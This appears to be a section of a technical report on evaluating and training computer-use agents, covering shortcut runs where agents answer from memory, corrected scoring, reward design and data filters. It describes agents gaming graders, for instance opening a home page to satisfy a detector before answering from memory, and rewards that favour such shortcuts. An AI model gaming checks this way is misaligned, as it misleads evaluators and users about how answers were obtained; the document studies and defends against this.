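Evaluators rarely publish enough for a reader to redo these calculations. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing AI models and agents, and none reported the number of failed, errored or skipped runs alongside the main score. The paper also regraded saved outputs from several benchmarks. Changing only the reporting rule could move a score by up to 20.9 points, and sometimes reversed the order of leading models.

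A report on a computer-use agent should include at least the following:

- The original score and the corrected score, with intervals. Counting shortcuts as failures is the best default for the corrected score, because it keeps every agent on the same tasks, never rewards a shortcut and needs no new runs. The report should describe it as a lower estimate of ability.
- The exclusion rule, fixed before anyone sees the results. On EVIDENT, a company could put either Claude or GPT ahead by choosing the rule afterwards. The rule should also cover failed attempts at a shortcut, undecidable runs and crashes.
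- Counts for each model of genuine successes, shortcuts, failures, undecidable runs and missing runs. From these a reader can calculate the score under the first two treatments. Results for each task also allow the third.
- The full table of reviewers' labels before adjudication.
- The traces, along with the exact model versions, the instructions and the grader's decisions.

A short main entry for Claude on the English tasks could read, "Claude attempted each of the 70 tasks once. It passed 56 and failed 14, for a score of 80.0%. Sixteen of the passes lacked the required evidence, and counting these shortcuts as failures lowers the score to 57.1%."

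EVIDENT shows why missing runs should be reported separately. Nam and colleagues obtained valid evaluations for 1,299 of 1,320 runs, but all the published success rates fit denominators of 70 and 150. The 21 missing runs therefore seem to count as failures, though they don't say so. Masters and colleagues propose publishing a "drops manifest" with every score, listing what the calculation left out and why.

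A later model could learn the answers from published traces. An evaluator can limit this risk by giving access only on request or by withholding the traces until the tasks are retired. Outside researchers still need some way to read the traces so they can check the labels that the corrected score depends on.

### Which claims survive

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a chain of inferences from a score to a capability, and from there to useful and safe deployment. Shortcuts weaken the first inference. How much this matters depends on the claim the score is used to support and on σ, the share of successes that were shortcuts. If the original score is *P*, counting shortcuts as failures gives *P*(1 − σ). On the English EVIDENT tasks, σ is 20% for Gemini, 29% for Claude and 12% for GPT.

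A ranking can survive a high shortcut rate if the rate is the same for every agent, because the correction then shrinks all the scores in proportion. Differences in the rate are what cause trouble. Agent A stays ahead of agent B only if

*P*ₐ(1 − σₐ) > *P*ᵦ(1 − σᵦ),

and the remaining gap also has to be larger than chance would explain. Close rankings often fail the second test even when they pass the first. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) corrected a faulty grader that had wrongly passed 1,244 of 4,320 runs, which lowered the overall pass rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. The correction changed which of the four models formed the leading group. But the top two ended up 1.2 points apart, with an interval from −3.5 to +6.0, so there was still no clear winner.

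A shortcut rate that is the same for an old model and a new one has little effect on claims of progress. But newer models may know more of the answers, so the rate can rise with the score. Suppose a score goes from 60% to 70%, and 5% of the old model's successes were shortcuts. The old model's corrected score is 57%, so the improvement disappears if more than about 19% of the new model's successes were shortcuts. The evaluator has to audit both models with the same detector and codebook.

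Claims about deployment usually involve a threshold. If a company needs an agent that can get 60% of its tasks right through the interface, a score of 80% is enough only if σ is below 25%. Claude's 80.0% on EVIDENT would not qualify, since its corrected score is 57.1%. If σ is estimated from a sample of reviewed runs, the company should use the upper end of the interval for σ. A company that cares only about correct answers can use the original score, but the corrected score is safer if its questions concern internal data.

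## Keeping shortcut runs out of training data

Shortcut runs can inflate a model's score, and training on them can also teach later models to take shortcuts. Developers record many agent runs, keep the ones that seem to have worked, and train new agents on them. If they check only the outcome, they will keep runs in which the agent recalled the answer along with runs in which it read the answer from the page.

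### From recorded runs to a trained model

Developers train models on runs in two main ways. In imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to predict the recorded action at each step of a selected run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks itself, a grader gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the actions in higher-reward attempts more likely.

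*NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of open models that went through both. The team trained them first on over 100,000 task runs selected by a judge model, then on about 3,000 long runs that had passed grading scripts, and finally with reinforcement learning on about 2,000 tasks.

Suppose a developer records 100 runs in which an agent recalls the answer and 100 in which it uses the interface. The recall runs succeed 50% of the time and take two steps each, while the interface runs succeed 60% of the time and take 20. A filter that keeps every success would keep 50 recall runs and 60 interface runs. The recall runs would supply 8% of the steps in the filtered set, but 45% of the examples of how to begin a task. If the developer instead made one run of each kind on every task and kept only the shorter success, recall runs would make up about 63% of the set.

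The recorded runs often come from a stronger model than the one in training. A large model may have correctly memorized the price of a sofa bed, but a small model that imitates it hasn't. The small model may learn only to state a plausible price without checking the interface.

### How a reward for the answer teaches recall

Reinforcement learning can produce the same habit without any recorded shortcuts. Suppose the same two strategies receive a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty of 0.01 for each step, which developers might add to discourage wandering.

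| Strategy | Success rate | Steps | Reward without step cost | Reward with step cost | With step cost, if recalled answers earn nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 50% | 2 | 0.50 | 0.48 | −0.02 |
| Genuine use | 60% | 20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Genuine use is more accurate, but recall receives a higher average reward once the penalty per step exceeds about 0.0056. *NorthCUA Technical Report* and other recent work use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task and favours those that score above the group's average. If half the attempts use each strategy, the average reward is 0.44, and training makes the agent more likely to use recall.

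Recall can be the better strategy even when there is no penalty for extra steps. The 50% might mean that the model always knows the answers to half the questions and never knows the rest. An agent that can tell which answers it knows could recall those and browse for the rest, for a success rate of 80%. Many users would be happy with that agent, but it would get less practice at operating the interface and would give a wrong answer whenever a remembered fact had changed.

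Real rewards can favour short runs too. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker vivo's AI lab, gives each run the reward

*R* = 0.5 × (*N*done / *N*nec) + 0.5 × (*N*nec / *T*),

where *N*nec is the number of sub-goals that a judge model considers necessary, *N*done is how many the agent reached, and *T* is the number of steps.

Suppose the judge decides that reporting a price takes four sub-goals: open the shop, find the product, open its page and report the price. An agent that reaches all four in 20 steps earns 0.60. An agent that recalls the price and stops after two steps reaches one sub-goal but earns 1.125, because the second term is larger for shorter runs. If the developers capped the second fraction at 1, which the published formula doesn't show, the second agent would still earn 0.625. The judge also rates each step, but the system centres those ratings on zero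 within each run, so they can't lower a short run's total. Many of vivo's tasks change something on the phone, which an agent can't do from memory, so the risk is probably smaller in practice than in this example.

Withholding the reward from recalled answers fixes the incentive, and the detector doesn't have to be very good. With the numbers in the table, genuine use of the interface gets more reward than recall if the detector catches over 16% of recalled successes and never rejects a genuine run. If it wrongly rejects 10% of genuine successes, it has to catch over 28% of recalled ones.

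The agent can also learn to satisfy the detector. If the rule requires only a visit to the right website, an agent that opens the home page and then answers from memory might need five steps and would still earn 0.45.

### What current filters look for

For *SoftwareGym*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build 182 desktop applications, then trained a small model on runs recorded in them. Two GPT-5.5 judges score every run from 0 to 1, and the researchers keep a run only if both scores are at least 0.8. The outcome judge receives up to the last five messages with their screenshots and must treat what the agent wrote as unverified. The process judge receives every message and up to ten evenly spaced screenshots.

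When the process judge sees ten screenshots from a 100-step run, a price that was visible at only one step has about a one in ten chance of appearing in them. The judge therefore often can't tell an agent that read the price from one that got lost and guessed. If it had to fail every run without visible evidence, it would reject many in which the agent did use the interface.

When an agent recalls an answer and finishes in two steps, the judge sees the whole run, but its instructions don't include checking whether the agent saw the information behind its answer. They do cover efficiency, so such a run might score well. The filter would therefore catch recalled answers only by chance. The invented applications give better protection because a model has few facts about them to recall.

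The NorthCUA evaluator is itself an agent and can investigate much further. It can retrieve any saved step or screenshot and inspect the live workspace through files, applications and the browser. To check a PDF export, for example, it can confirm that the agent being evaluated issued the export command, that the file exists, and that its contents match the source workbook. It also rates the process separately from the result, to "distinguish reliable demonstrations from fragile paths to the same result".

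An evaluator with this access could check whether the agent opened the workbook before reporting a total. But it derives its completion criteria from the user's request, which may ask only for the right total. It would catch a wrong guess by comparing it with the workbook, but it would catch a correct guess only if the process rating happened to reveal it.

The NorthCUA team does more to prevent agents from answering from memory when it writes the tasks. For some long office tasks, a program generates fictional facts, such as an approved budget, and puts them in the files but not in the request.

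BlueLM-GUI uses three evaluators to judge each run. One checks the phone's own data, such as its files and settings. The other two check the milestones along the way and whether the whole route makes sense. If the phone's data can establish the result, the first evaluator's verdict of failure is final, and its verdict of success stands unless both of the others find that the run failed. If the data can't establish the result, the other two must agree, and a person decides if they don't.

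The phone's data can't show where a spoken answer came from, so many answer tasks would depend on the two judges that read the trace. If opening the product page is one of the milestones, the judges might catch an agent that recalled a price from memory. Such a catch would still be accidental, but it is more likely than with the other filters.

*BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* also describes a check more relevant to shortcuts, in which the agent writes down what it observes before each action and the description must match the screenshot. This should catch a price that the agent falsely claims to see, but not one that it gives without mentioning the screen. When the check fails, the system regenerates the material until it passes. If regeneration changes the stated reason but not the action, it could remove the clearest sign of a shortcut while leaving the shortcut in the data.

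*DeskForge* (Gurbuz, Nassar and colleagues, 2026) filters single clicks instead of whole runs. A program clicked around in Linux desktops and recorded 917,000 clicks, with the screens before and after each one. A language model then wrote instructions that a click would carry out, such as "Open a new tab". The model had to decline if the click had no clear purpose or the instruction didn't identify one target on the earlier screen. One reviewer judged 97.8% of 180 randomly chosen instructions to be sound.

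This filter improves GUI grounding, the skill of finding the right control. It doesn't target recalled answers, because a single click has no answer to recall. A model could still memorise where a button usually is, but Gurbuz and colleagues make this harder by varying the window layout, visual style and resolution.

Their rule would be more useful against recall if developers applied it to whole runs, checking whether someone could work out the answer from the recorded screens alone. *APTBench* (2025) uses a version of this check for search agents. After a model has confirmed that the answer is right, people check that it can be derived from the searches and pages in the trace. This targets recalled answers directly, but people have to read the traces.

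### Removing questions the model already knows

Search-agent developers have a method that takes fewer resources. They remove questions that allow shortcuts before training. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a recipe that began with 36,614 questions. The developers ran the model eight times on each with its tools disabled and dropped the question if any answer was correct, because training on such questions "rewards toolfree shortcuts rather than research behavior".

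This strict rule has about an 83% chance of removing a question that the model recalls on one attempt in five, but only about a one-in-three chance of removing a question that it recalls on one attempt in 20.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also excludes questions that a model can answer without search and questions whose text reveals the answer. Beam's developers then looked at the pages the model had searched and blocked addresses that showed a question with its answer, a shortcut that testing without search would miss.

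Filtering tasks by difficulty does not replace checking runs for shortcuts. The NorthCUA team chooses reinforcement-learning tasks on which the model's attempts had different outcomes, and vivo retires tasks that its model always passes. These filters remove questions whose answers the model recalls every time, but keep those whose answers it recalls half the time. Eight attempts at such a question have a 99% chance of including both a success and a failure, so the question looks ideal for training.

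Another option is to train agents in fictional settings. *PhantomEnvironments* (2026) does this and instructs agents to answer only from search results. If an agent ignores the instruction and relies on memory, that helps it little because the setting is fictional.

### Does removing ungrounded runs make better agents?

The argument for filtering out shortcut runs is strong, but the experiments behind these systems don't isolate the effect of doing so. *Rufus-Air* lists data filtering among the three choices that mattered most, but that category includes filtering by difficulty. Jin and colleagues compared runs from different software rather than grounded runs with ungrounded ones.

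In the nearest comparison from computer use, researchers at vivo replaced one overall judgment with a list of conditions, each tied to a particular screen, and required all of them to hold. The trained model's success rate rose from 72.5% to 77.4% on a test of 150 tasks, a difference of about seven tasks. The judge also made five passes over each run instead of one, so the gain can't all be attributed to the stricter conditions. Few of the newly rejected runs may have involved answering from memory.

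A controlled test would train two copies of the same model on the same number of steps. The developer would remove the ungrounded successes from one copy's training data and an equal number of random successes, matched for length and difficulty, from the other's. Both copies would then do tasks in which values on the page had been changed. If filtering works, the first copy should report the changed values more often than the second, without doing worse on ordinary tasks.

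### What filtering costs

The closed-book filter in *Rufus-Air* removed roughly a quarter of the questions, or about 9,000. A second filter kept only questions that the model answered correctly in one to three of eight attempts with its tools. This left about 2,200, so selecting for difficulty removed far more questions than filtering out what the model already knew. *RECON* (2026), a test of agents' memory, used a more lenient closed-book filter that removed a question only when several of three models answered it correctly without the source material. This removed a smaller share, 190 of 1,604 questions (11.8%), though the two sets of questions are too different for a direct comparison.

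The lost questions are likely to be the easier ones, which may be necessary for training a weak model. Comparing outcomes gives GRPO no training signal when every attempt at a task fails. If a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts, about two in three groups of eight attempts contain no success.

Removing a whole question also discards runs in which the model knew the answer but still read the page properly. Checking each run for evidence that the model read the page keeps those runs, but it takes more work. Developers can start with a quick closed-book test and then check only the runs on questions that the model could answer.

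Developers can also repair a shortcut run instead of dropping it. The vivo researchers already repair failed runs, either by having a stronger model correct one bad step or by cutting the run short and rewriting the request to fit what remains. The same methods could work on shortcuts. In the WebMD run, a developer could replace the final answer with a click on a relevant article, or keep only the search and change the request to "Search WebMD for burnout". The corrected click would supply only one good step, because there is no recording of what happens after it.

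A filter can also remove runs that rely on prior knowledge the agent should use, such as how the software works. NorthCUA supplies such knowledge on hard tasks. It turns lessons from earlier attempts into written procedures, has a separate agent test them, and keeps them in the context of the runs it trains on. A filter that required on-screen support for every decision would throw out many of those runs.

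An agent trained only on runs that look everything up may become slow and overcautious. The developer of a general assistant might accept answers from memory for facts that don't change, but require evidence of a lookup for prices, stock levels and the user's own files. Keeping only runs that look everything up makes more sense for an agent that has to operate unfamiliar software.

### How released traces spoil a task

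Even if a task stays the same, a model may no longer need the screen to solve it once its traces become public. Suppose the task is to find how many places are left on a museum tour, and the test site always shows 12. A developer publishes successful traces, each containing the question, the page and the answer, so that others can check the score. A later model trained on those traces can answer 12 without opening the site.

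For state tasks, the trace reveals the actions. On OSWorld, a script that repeated a model's recorded clicks performed as well as the model itself, so a model that memorised those clicks might also pass many of the tasks without reading the screen.

Developers may train on tasks and traces deliberately or collect them along with other web pages. An agent may also find a published answer during a search, and its run may then pass the outcome filter and enter the training data. Developers also base new tasks on existing ones. The NorthCUA team starts from task datasets that come with grading scripts, then extracts part of a task, changes its conditions or joins it to another. Changing which records qualify also changes the answer, but if the new task keeps the old data, an agent trained on it can still learn facts about that data.

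Jin and colleagues show how much the source of the runs can matter by training the same model on runs from their own applications, from OSWorld's applications, or from both. The table gives the percentage of test tasks that each version solved at least once in three attempts.

| Source of training runs | OSWorld | SoftwareGym-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.4 | 25.8 |
| Invented applications | 57.0 | 40.0 |
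| OSWorld's applications | 61.5 | 33.3 |
| Both | 58.6 | 47.5 |

Training on OSWorld runs raised the OSWorld score by 20 points and the other score by under eight. Training on the invented applications raised the two scores by about 16 and 14 points. The larger OSWorld gain from training on OSWorld runs could come from practice with the same programs or from overlap between the training and test tasks, and these scores don't show which. The 57.0% score is better evidence of general skill, because the version that earned it was trained on no OSWorld applications, tasks or traces.

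Developers can reduce the risk by excluding test tasks and their close variants from training, and by splitting data by source instead of by run. Gurbuz and colleagues, for instance, keep all captures of one desktop scene on the same side of the split. But a test's publishers can't control what data later developers collect, so drawing new values at every reset protects better.
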